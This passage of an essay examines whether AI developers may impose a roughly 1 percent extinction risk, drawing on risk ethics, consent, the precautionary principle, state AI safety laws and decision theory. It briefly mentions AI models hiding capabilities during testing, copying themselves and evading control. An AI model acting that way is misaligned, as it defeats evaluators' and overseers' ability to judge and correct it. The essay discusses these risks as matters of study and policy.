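Sven Ove Hansson's view in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) is more workable. He holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but other considerations can override this right. He considers it acceptable to expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly everybody benefits from the roads.

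Road traffic suggests that a 1 percent risk of death is not always intolerable. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so an American's lifetime chance of dying that way is a little under 1 percent. People accept this partly because they use the roads themselves. They also insist on driving tests, speed limits and working brakes, and the usefulness of roads wouldn't excuse a driver whose brakes were faulty.

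AI development with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe might pass Hansson's test, but only if people in poor countries received a fair share of the benefits, because they would bear the same risk as everyone else. Developers would also have to take the kind of precautions that make the road system defensible.

### Justifying the risk to each person

On another account, the developer acts wrongly if she could not justify her conduct to each person it affects. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. He compares people's objections one at a time and doesn't add them up, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh a death.

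Philosophers who accept this idea disagree about how to handle risk. If a victim's death counts in full however unlikely it was, air travel looks wrong, because a few passengers die each year so that the others can travel faster. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) defends judging a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. Each air passenger can reasonably accept a tiny chance of death in exchange for a useful journey.

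By this standard, a person with 40 years left can ask what she will get in return for a 1 percent risk of death, which shortens her life expectancy by about five months. Someone who expects AI to cure her illness may consider that a good exchange, but a farmer who will never benefit can reasonably object.

Even people who gain overall can object if the developer refused a precaution that would have made them better off still. Suppose $10 billion would lower a 1 percent risk to 0.9 percent. That is about $1.25 for each person alive, and it would give someone with 40 years left an extra two weeks of life expectancy. It is hard to see how a developer could justify to her saving the $1.25 instead.

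Because Scanlon's approach doesn't add objections together, it requires less of a person whose own contribution is small. The engineer who raises the probability of extinction by one in a million exposes each individual to about the same danger as a 100-mile drive. Nobody has a very strong complaint about that on her own behalf, whereas the Hand formula adds up the risk to everyone, which comes to 8,000 expected deaths. It would be odd, though, if the number of people at risk made no difference, and many philosophers consider this a serious problem for Scanlon.

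If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, the accounts from Hand, Hansson and Frick all support cheap precautions that achieve a lot. They are less clear about a delay of several years. A sick man who would die while waiting could reasonably object to the delay, and a healthy young woman could reasonably object to going ahead. Under Hand's formula, we would add up the lives on each side, but under Scanlon's approach, we have to decide whose objection is stronger.

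### Whether people could consent

Much of this difficulty would disappear if the people exposed to the risk had agreed to it. Doctors need a patient's informed consent before a dangerous operation, and at first sight a developer who might kill everyone should need consent too.

Häggström explains that informed consent doesn't carry over easily to projects that affect large numbers of people, because none could go ahead if each person had a veto. Even if only one person in a million refused to accept advanced AI, there would be 8,000 vetoes. The same rule would have blocked much of the technology that made people richer. But Hansson, whom Häggström cites, thinks that anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals can't opt out.

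Häggström therefore asks for collective consent. He wants democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well. When he wrote in August 2025, he saw neither condition met. AI has since become more prominent in politics. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the Democrats who won back Congress in November 2026 stress the need to regulate it. Still, we can't read that result as a decision about what probability of extinction is acceptable.

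When a government approves a power station over the objections of some people who live nearby, they may accept the decision because they had a vote. But about 96 percent of the world's people are not American and have no vote on what American companies build. An international agreement would come closer to collective consent, at least where the governments that signed it answered to their own people.

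Agreeing to a risk also doesn't mean agreeing to carelessness. If the taxi passengers had agreed to the jump, they wouldn't have agreed to the driver attempting it on worn tyres. A vote in favor of advanced AI might make it permissible to build, but developers would still owe people the precautions that premise 4 describes.

### "Big bang, low bar"

Price thinks people can safely ignore a possible disaster only if it is unlikely enough, and the worse the disaster, the more unlikely it has to be. He calls this principle "big bang, low bar". He was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

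Price concludes that people who dismiss the danger have a heavier burden of proof than those who take it seriously. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many healthy patients as possible heart attack cases, because missing a real heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse.

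The emergency room can accept so many false alarms because it costs little to keep a healthy patient under observation. Doctors don't perform heart surgery on everyone with chest pain. Similarly, Price's principle is a good reason to investigate a 1 percent risk of extinction and take inexpensive precautions. It provides less support for a long delay, because people might die as a result of the delay even if the alarm was false.

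One such investigation concerned the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had wondered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it probably wouldn't, but the stakes were so high that three of them studied the question more closely. Häggström quotes their report, dated 1946, which found ignition very unlikely but described further work as "highly desirable". The test had gone ahead anyway. The people who approved it didn't know, as we do now, that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited.

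Häggström finds the same mix of reassurance and doubt in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The company judged that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources without human help, said that the risks needed more research, and released it. Investigating a danger is part of taking care, but the developer also has to decide how much remaining doubt she can accept and still go ahead.

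### The precautionary principle

Regulators, especially in Europe, sometimes appeal to the related precautionary principle, which people often present as an alternative to cost-benefit analysis. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, commenting on the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues, roughly defines it as the principle that decision-makers should not choose a policy that has a suitable likelihood of causing very serious harm. This definition leaves open how likely the harm has to be.

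Cass Sunstein makes the standard objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions carry risks too. Keeping a new drug off the market may protect patients from side effects but leave them to die of the disease. A pause in AI development could postpone cures or give a careless company the lead. If the precautionary principle rules out every option that might cause very serious harm, it rules out both building AI and pausing, and so offers no way to choose between them.

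Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) restricts the precautionary principle to a narrow class of decisions. People should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only when they lack reliable probabilities, have little to gain beyond what the cautious option would secure, and face alternatives that could lead to something unacceptable. The threats they consider must also be realistic. A developer who puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent on weak evidence could agree that most of these conditions are met. But it is doubtful that people have little to gain, because someone dying of cancer might gain decades of life from advanced AI.

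Daniel Steel answers Sunstein more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He requires a precaution to be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle used to support it must not also count against it. Suppose a developer thinks a 1 percent chance of extinction is enough to require action. She can't use that standard to support a pause if she also sees a 1 percent chance that the pause would lead to extinction, but she can use it to support incident reporting, which has no comparable danger. Steel also favors the less costly precautions among those that pass this test.

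This is a good answer to Sunstein, but the principle has the same difficulty with divided risks as the thresholds for ignoring small probabilities. Vredenburgh points out that the principle may even require a release considered on its own, because the benefits are large, while recommending caution about all the releases together. Its threshold is also likely to be vague, so no single release will seem to cross it. She expects politicians to focus on the short term, as they have with climate change.

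Some people expect governments to act only after a serious accident. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of an accident would be using the accident's victims as a mere means of protecting everyone else. The regulator has a duty to protect the victims as well.

### What other industries tolerate

Other industries have had to decide how small a risk of disaster should be. The table compares some of their targets and estimates with the developer's 1 percent.

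| Risk | Probability | Who is in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a space shuttle, NASA managers' aim | 1 in 100,000 per launch | The crew |
| Loss of a space shuttle, NASA engineers' estimate | 1 in 100 per launch | The crew |
| Serious accident on a commercial flight, Price's estimate | 1 in 10 million per flight | Everyone aboard |
| Prompt death from a reactor accident, US safety goal | About 1 in 2 million per year | Each person living near the plant |
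| Extinction from AI, the developer's credence | 1 in 100 for AI development as a whole | Everyone |

The space shuttle flew 135 times and was lost twice, so the engineers' estimates of the risk were much more accurate than the managers'. A developer who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1 percent thinks that AI exposes everyone on Earth to about the risk that astronauts faced on a single shuttle flight. Unlike the astronauts, most of those people have not volunteered for the risk or been trained for it.

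Price gets the figure of one in 10 million for flights by assuming 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year. He suggests it as a very crude upper limit for the risk of AI killing everyone. The developer's 1 percent is 100,000 times higher, though the comparison is a little unfair to her because it compares one flight with all of AI development. Price's limit is not especially strict in other respects, since a one in 10 million chance of extinction still means 800 expected deaths.

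In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than a thousandth to a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from other accidents, or about one in two million a year. A 1 percent risk of death from AI, spread evenly over the years until 2100, is about one in 7,400 a year for each person, or about 270 times the nuclear goal.

The commission also uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core, and one in 100,000 for a large early release of radiation. The worse accident has to be ten times less likely, as Price's principle would suggest. Engineers can estimate these probabilities by studying how pumps, valves and power supplies fail. AI developers have no equally good way to show they have met such a target, so a numerical limit would be much harder to enforce.

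### Company frameworks and state laws

NASA had officials with the authority to stop a launch. When Price wrote in 2023, no institution had a similar role for AI, and he thought the responsibility fell on anyone who could influence the debate. AI companies were starting to write rules for themselves.

Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that year. OpenAI promised to test its models for dangerous abilities in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would rate the risk in each area from low to critical, and the highest rating would determine whether it could release the model. Anthropic and Google had similar frameworks.

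Häggström thinks such tests will fail when they matter most. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and a capable model might hide its abilities during testing. OpenAI later listed this kind of deception among the abilities it was studying but not yet testing for under the framework.

Three American states have since turned parts of this voluntary system into law. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, how it reduces the danger, and how it manages models that only its own staff use.

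Before releasing a new model, these companies also have to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. If people are in imminent danger, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without human supervision, or evading control. The definition covers extinction caused in one of these ways, but it also covers far smaller disasters, so a company that considers extinction impossible still has risks to assess.

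The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and requires a similar framework, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect.

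Illinois passed a third law in July 2026, becoming the first state to require independent yearly audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors can't have a financial interest in the company, and their pay can't depend on the result. The auditors check whether the company has complied with the law, not whether its models are safe enough to release. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

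These duties depend on the size of the model and, for the most demanding ones, the company's revenue, regardless of how likely the developer thinks a catastrophe is. An executive who puts the risk at one in a billion has to publish a framework, as does one who puts it at 20 percent.

Similarly, all three states forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who wrongly tells the public that his models pose no such risk therefore needs reasonable grounds for the claim as well as a sincere belief in it.

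A company's beliefs about the risk can still affect how careful it is, because each company chooses its own thresholds for danger. A skeptical company could write an undemanding safety framework and fully comply with it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws don't set a maximum probability of catastrophe or require every precaution that is worth its cost.

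The California Legislature's findings, which introduce its law, come close to premise 4 by calling for due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". But the findings only explain the law's purpose, and the duties it imposes are narrower. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes an earlier version of New York's bill that went further and would have stopped developers from releasing a model they judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state later replaced that version with the current one.

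Courts may decide that developers owe more than these laws require, and New York's law expressly leaves other legal duties in place. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

The same month, four advocacy groups asked a California court to stop five leading companies from developing or releasing new models. Swenson reports that their case relies partly on the companies' admissions that AI could someday destroy humanity. A company that has said this publicly will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. Both lawsuits are at an early stage, and the companies may defeat them.

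California's leaders also want stricter rules. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes the governor's proposal for baseline safety standards, compulsory outside oversight, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a power to shut systems down in an emergency. The attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). Neither plan is law as of early December 2026. If the state adopted baseline standards, a skeptical company could no longer meet its obligations just by following its own lenient framework.

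## The right to act on one's best estimate

According to premise 5, a developer who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1 percent still owes the precautions to the people she endangers. She may accept that she owes them something but think she has done enough, because she has looked at the evidence honestly and concluded that AI will almost certainly be safe. She may object that everyone has to act on their own best estimate.

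Her defence could mean several things. She may be claiming a right to act as if the hypothesis she finds most likely were true. She may be saying that she knows AI is safe, or at least justifiably believes it, and that people can rely on what they know. Or she may be relying on her own probability of 1 percent and see no reason to replace it with a more worried person's 20 percent.

### Acting as if the likeliest hypothesis were true

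People routinely act on the most likely hypothesis, and often they are right to. A mechanic who hears a squeal from the front wheels replaces the brake pads, because worn pads are the usual cause. Trying to allow for every hypothesis can also produce a plan that fits none of them. For example, spending months testing an AI product looks like a mistake whether AI is safe or is going to kill everyone, because in the first case testing delays a useful product needlessly and in the second the company should cancel it.

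An example from the philosopher Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991) shows why this reasoning fails. A doctor, Jill, is treating John for a skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe A, even though she is certain that one of the other drugs would do him more good. She should prescribe A even if she were 99 percent sure that B was the cure, because clearer skin isn't worth a 1 percent chance of killing him.

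The developer's choice has the same structure. The table's values are invented, but they reflect the idea that testing has a small downside if AI is safe and prevents most of the harm if it isn't.

| | AI is safe (99%) | AI is unsafe (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −10,000 | −90.1 |
| Test first | 9 | −100 | 7.91 |
| Cancel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing now has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10,000, or −90.1. Testing first has an expected value of 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 100, or 7.91. Testing is therefore the best choice, although it is second best whether AI is safe or unsafe. Compared with testing, releasing now gains 1 if AI is safe and loses 9,900 if it is unsafe.

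With these values, testing is the best option if the chance that AI is unsafe is between about one in 9,900 and about 8.3 percent. Below that range, releasing is better, and above it, cancelling is better. Even if the developer is right that AI is far more likely to be safe than unsafe, the chance that it is unsafe may still be far too high for her to act as if it were safe.

The most likely hypothesis may still be improbable. Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, gives the example of a television pundit who says of a football competition, "I think Tranmere will win." She may mean only that Tranmere has a better chance than any other team, which could be true even if that chance is small. Similarly, a developer who compared ten accounts of how AI might turn out could find that the most likely one had a probability of 15 percent. Nobody should risk eight billion lives on that account just because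 the other nine are less likely.

Some philosophers hold that the right act is whichever one turns out best, so if AI is safe, releasing it at once was right. This may be a reasonable use of the word "right", but it doesn't help anyone who has to choose beforehand. Jill knows that drug A is not the right one in this sense, but she should still prescribe it. Fred Feldman, who retells the case, doubts that expected value makes morality more practical, because ordinary people can't use it to work out what to do. That worry is fair when the options have similar value, but the developer doesn't need an exact calculation to see the problem with risking 9,900 to gain 1.

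### Relying on what one knows

She could answer that she knows AI won't destroy humanity, much as she knows that her office is on the third floor, so she isn't betting on a hypothesis. People don't normally calculate the expected harm from things they know to be false. Nobody could plan anything without some right to rely on knowledge. Weatherson (2024) points out in *Knowledge* that someone cooking for friends starts from what she knows about their tastes and what is in the kitchen. If the cook could use only what was absolutely certain, she would have almost nothing to start from.

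Hawthorne and Stanley turn this thought into a principle in *Knowledge and Action*. When a choice depends on whether a claim is true, a person may treat the claim as a reason for acting if and only if she knows it. The developer's choice depends on whether AI is safe, because releasing is best if it is and cancelling is best if it isn't. If she knew that AI was safe, she could ignore the column for unsafe AI and release the system, since 10 is more than 9.

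However, the words "only if" mean that confidence without knowledge is not enough. Hawthorne and Stanley describe a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a first prize of $5,000. A ticket holder is offered one cent for her ticket and reasons that she should accept, since she will lose and the ticket will bring her nothing. Her belief that she will lose is 99.99 percent likely to be true, but selling is absurd because the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. Hawthorne and Stanley say her reasoning fails because she doesn't know that she will lose. The developer is even less sure that AI is safe, at 99 percent.

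Hawthorne and Stanley also connect knowledge with negligence. A parent who lets a child play near a dog without knowing whether it bites, or a doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe, can't escape criticism by pointing out that nothing bad happened or by saying that they felt very confident. Hawthorne and Stanley do allow that someone who had every reason to think she knew may deserve little blame for being wrong. It is much harder to excuse someone who was aware that she didn't know, and a developer who has told the public that the risk is 1 percent can hardly claim she thought she knew it was zero.

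People can act sensibly on uncertain claims, which may seem to conflict with this principle. *Partial Reliance* (Schulz 2022) gives the example of a walker who takes an umbrella because she thinks there is a 40 percent chance of rain. Her decision is sensible even though she doesn't know that it will rain. Hawthorne and Stanley answer that she knows there is a substantial chance of rain, and acts on that. If she had known that it would rain, she might have cancelled the walk. Schulz prefers to say that she relies partially on the claim that it will rain, to a degree that matches her credence, and that people need knowledge only when they rely on a claim fully.

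On both accounts, a small chance can be a good reason for modest action without being a reason for drastic action. The developer's 1 percent supports testing, much as a chance of rain supports taking an umbrella, but it gives her no reason to act as if she knew disaster was coming.

### Knowledge when the odds are long

Suppose she insists that she does know. The principle then seems to permit her to release the system without testing it, however bad the result would be if she were wrong. Heil (2024), in *How to act on what you know*, discusses a case that makes this hard to accept. A volunteer in a psychology study gets a jelly bean for each correct answer about Roman history and an extremely painful electric shock for each wrong one. She can also decline to answer. The first question is when Julius Caesar was born, and she knows it was in 100 BC.

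If knowing something means treating it as certain, she should answer, because a jelly bean is better than nothing, but very few people would answer in her place. Heil values the jelly bean for a right answer at 1 and the shock for a wrong one at −1,000. If there is a 90 percent chance that her memory is right, answering has an expected value of −99.1.

Weatherson's example of Blaise is closer to the developer's situation. Blaise has read in a reliable book that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. A supernatural visitor then offers him a bet. If the date is correct, a baby will enjoy one second of pure joy. If it is wrong, all of humanity will spend eternity in "The Bad Place". Blaise takes the bet and wins. Most people think he did something horribly wrong, even though he seemed to know the date and nobody was harmed.

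In Weatherson's view, Blaise knew the date while he was reading but stopped knowing it when he had to decide about the bet. Weatherson attributes this loss to long odds, which can arise even when little is at stake, while other philosophers who think knowledge can disappear in this way usually attribute it to high stakes. For example, a player called Anisa can win $50 by choosing one of two sentences and saying correctly whether it is true. One says that two plus two equals four, and the other gives the date of Agincourt. If she chooses the sentence about Agincourt, she takes a small risk for no reason, and Weatherson thinks this shows she no longer knows the date for the purposes of the game.

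He adds that people often stop knowing something when they could easily check it before acting. Both conditions apply to the developer, because releasing without testing means accepting odds of 9,900 to 1, and a test would let her check. She may know that AI is safe when she chats about it over dinner but not when she has to decide about the release.

Many philosophers find it hard to believe that offering someone a bet could destroy her knowledge, but it is easier to accept that the offer should change how she reasons. In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (2014), Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder treat outright belief as partly a habit of reasoning as if something were true, which should give way when the possibility of error matters enough.

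Weatherson makes a similar point with the philosopher Frank Ramsey's comparison of beliefs to maps. A street directory is excellent for driving around Melbourne but nearly useless for a hike, because it leaves out hills and many paths. Someone who took it hiking anyway would be irrationally stubborn. Similarly, "AI won't kill us" may be a good map for a developer deciding whether to save for retirement, but it leaves out what she most needs to know when deciding whether to release a powerful system.

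He also suggests a way to tell whether a person is taking something as given. The developer can ask herself what to do about the release, and then what to do about it if AI is safe. If she answers "test it" to the first question and "release it" to the second, she isn't relying on AI being safe, however sincerely she says she believes it.

Heil would let the developer keep her knowledge but change how she uses it. In one of his examples, a pilot landing an old plane in fog at night relies on her altimeter, but she watches for signs that it has failed and has another on her phone. Heil calls this *fallible reliance*. His method weights the possibility of error by the chance that the person doesn't really know. If there is a 1 percent chance that the developer doesn't really know that AI is safe, the expected values are the same as those in the table, and she should test.

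An advantage of this method is that the developer doesn't have to doubt everything at once. Some philosophers hold that when the stakes are high, people should treat as certain only their most secure knowledge. Heil objects, using the example of a mother going camping. She is very sure that she turned on the automatic feeder that keeps the cat alive, and less sure that she packed the coffee and 99 other small items. Because the cat's life is at stake, the stricter view requires her to worry about the coffee too, and she ends up at a dull campsite near home. With this method, a developer can take it for granted that her product will sell while keeping an open mind about whether it could escape human control.

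Weatherson sorts the possible views on such cases into four groups. The table applies them to a developer who has excellent evidence that AI is safe and happens to be right.

| Family of views | Does she know that AI is safe? | May she release it without testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptical | No, because almost nobody knows anything of this kind | No |
| Pragmatist | Not while she is making this decision | No |
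| Orthodox | Yes, but knowing doesn't settle what she should do | No |
| Epistemicist | Yes, and she may act on what she knows | Yes |

### What it would take to keep the excuse

A determined defender can choose the last row. Weatherson concedes that every family of views, including his own, has some implausible consequence. On the orthodox view, for instance, a sensible person in Blaise's position would have to say that the battle took place in 1415 but that she is refusing the bet because it might not have, which sounds like a contradiction. The epistemicist avoids this by saying that Blaise was right to take the bet.

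Hawthorne and Stanley suggest a way to make this easier to accept. Someone who knows the date and takes the bet may be acting as she should on that occasion, while showing a trait that would lead to disaster on others. People can't always tell whether they know something or only seem to, so a person who would stake humanity on a date she knows would also stake it on some dates she has misremembered.

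Knowing that an AI system is safe can feel exactly the same as being mistakenly convinced of it. If a company let its staff skip tests whenever they knew a system was safe, they would in practice skip tests whenever they felt sure, including when they were wrong.

This defence is also hard to reconcile with the developer's own credence. Hawthorne and Stanley favor a theory on which whatever a person knows has a probability of 1. If she accepts it, she can't say both that she knows AI is safe and that there is a 1 percent chance it isn't. To defend her claim to knowledge, she has to withdraw the 1 percent estimate, which means rejecting premise 1 rather than premise 5. She then needs an argument strong enough to rule out the risk.

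If she says instead that knowledge allows a 1 percent chance of error and is always enough to act on, then the demolition firm that is 99 percent sure the flats are empty could skip the search, as long as the flats really were empty and its evidence was good enough for knowledge. Requiring only justified belief, which many epistemologists think is enough for action, makes the problem worse. The volunteer in the jelly bean study has a justified belief about Caesar too, and she still shouldn't answer.

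### Using one's own probability

The developer may stop appealing to knowledge and agree to decide by probabilities, but insist on using her own. She has good reasons for this. Everyone has to deliberate from her own point of view, and even a person who defers to a forecaster does so because she judges the forecaster to be reliable. There is also no neutral number for her to adopt, since the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller project settled on 20 percent and 0.12 percent.

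Requiring everyone to use the highest probability anyone offers would also be a mistake. In 2008, two men asked a court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, took the question seriously without adopting the critics' estimate. It asked physicists to examine the danger, published their reasons for thinking there was none, and switched the machine on.

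Other people's estimates are evidence, so a developer's own estimate should reflect them. Suppose she thinks there is a one in 100,000 chance that AI is unsafe. With the values in the release example, she should release without testing. But she knows that many informed people put the chance at 10 percent. If she allows just a 1 percent chance that they have read the evidence correctly and she hasn't, her estimate should rise to about 0.1 percent, which is ten times the level at which testing becomes the better choice.

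How far a developer should move toward her critics' estimates is a matter of judgment. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start with the same credences and know one another's conclusions can't keep disagreeing. Real people start with different credences, so a developer can listen to her critics and still reasonably disagree.

She can't expect sincerity alone to protect her. In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer stacked hay close to his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that the stack might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The stack caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgment. The court held him to the care that an ordinary prudent person would take, because individual judgment would be a standard "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual".

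Careful people disagree much more about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe than about how likely damp hay is to catch fire, so the standard of ordinary prudence doesn't determine a single probability. It allows a developer to use a lower estimate than her critics do, but not one so low that she could have reached it only by ignoring them.

### The unilateralist's curse

Acting on one's own probability estimate causes a further problem when any one of several people can impose the same risk on everyone. In 1859, a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia so he could hunt them. "The introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm," he reportedly said. Many other people could have brought in rabbits and hadn't, but it took only one person who underestimated the danger for rabbits to destroy large areas of farmland.

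Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this follows from simple arithmetic. If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful project to be a good one, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The table gives the result for a dangerous AI system that any of several companies could release.

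| Companies deciding separately | Each wrong 10% of the time | Each wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% |

Each company in this example is unbiased, wants what is best for everyone, and is right at least nine times out of ten, but the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) says in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, since no other bidder thought the item was worth that price.

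Sensible bidders protect themselves by offering less than they think the item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues recommend similar caution to people who could go ahead with a project without anyone else's agreement. Each should first ask how good the project is likely to be if everyone else has looked at it and declined. One version of their model measures net benefit in units where 1 is the typical size of a person's error. If only one person can act, she should do so whenever her estimate is above zero. If two people can, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, each should wait for one above 1.

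The developer can follow this advice and still use her own probability. Suppose she starts with a 1 percent credence that a new system is dangerous, and her company and four others each examine it with a method that is right nine times out of ten. Her own examination finds no danger, which lowers her credence to about 0.1 percent. Then she learns that the other four all judged the system dangerous. If the five companies' errors are independent, her credence should rise to about 88 percent.

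She may have good reasons to change her estimate by less than that. If the other four all relied on a single test, their agreement counts as one result, and her credence returns to 1 percent. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who disagree should first share their data and reasoning, which would reveal problems like this. They admit that sharing can be slow or dangerous, and that people sometimes still disagree afterward.

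The curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of ten regulators could block a beneficial system, and each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly condemning it, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one would block it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto that five countries hold in the United Nations Security Council. Anyone who objects to letting the most optimistic company decide for everybody has the same reason to object to letting the most pessimistic critic decide.

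It is less clear how well the model fits AI companies today. Several are building similar systems, so a developer who goes ahead is not a lone dissenter like Austin. But people who considered the work too dangerous mostly didn't start such companies, and some who later came to that view have left. Agreement among the people who remain is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The model leaves out commercial pressure, which gives them another reason to err towards releasing.

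Better tests can reduce the curse by making each company less likely to misjudge a dangerous system. In the table, halving the error rate lowers the chance that at least one of five companies releases the system from 41 to 23 percent. A company that skips its tests is more likely to be the one that makes the industry's worst misjudgment.

### Freedom and contested beliefs

People who value freedom have reason to be wary of this deference. A society where people needed their critics' agreement to try anything new would achieve very little. Reformers, inventors and scientists have often gone ahead when most people around them disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that acting without society's consent has usually been beneficial, and notes that even Bostrom and his co-authors don't think history clearly supports their principle.

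This is a good reason not to apply the principle everywhere, but it is a weaker one when the possible harm is extinction, because the historical record can contain only gambles that humanity survived. Australia could put up fences and assess the damage from Austin's mistake, but nobody would be left to record a mistake about an AI system that killed everyone.

The liberal objection can also be a claim about what governments may do. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of contested forecasts. The philosopher John Rawls made a related argument in *Political Liberalism* (1993), that citizens should settle fundamental political questions by reasons that others could reasonably be expected to accept. Someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will kill us may be thinking clearly and still be unable to offer other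 citizens such a reason.

In the liberal tradition, this freedom does not include a right to endanger other people. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against someone to prevent harm to others, though not merely for his own good. A driver who is convinced he drives well after four pints still has to obey the alcohol limit, because other people use the road.

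The comparison is imperfect because crash statistics show that drunk drivers are dangerous, and no such statistics exist for advanced AI. The liberal objection therefore keeps some force against the most drastic measures, but it has much less against measures that people with very different estimates can support. If the release example stands for AI development as a whole, anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above one in 9,900 should prefer testing to immediate release. That includes both the skeptics who said 0.12 percent and the worried forecasters who said 20 percent. Only people with estimates above about 8.3 percent should prefer to cancel. A government that banned the technology would be imposing the worried group's estimate on everyone else, but one that required testing would not.

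The example's values are invented, and a law covering a single release would have to consider that release's share of the risk. Even so, a government doesn't have to decide who is right about the probability before requiring a precaution that nearly all sides support.

The liberal objection is about what others may force the developer to do. Newspapers have a right to publish cruel stories about private people, but an editor who does so may still be acting badly. Similarly, even if the developer shows that no government should force her to test her system, she may still be wronging the people she endangers if she releases it untested.
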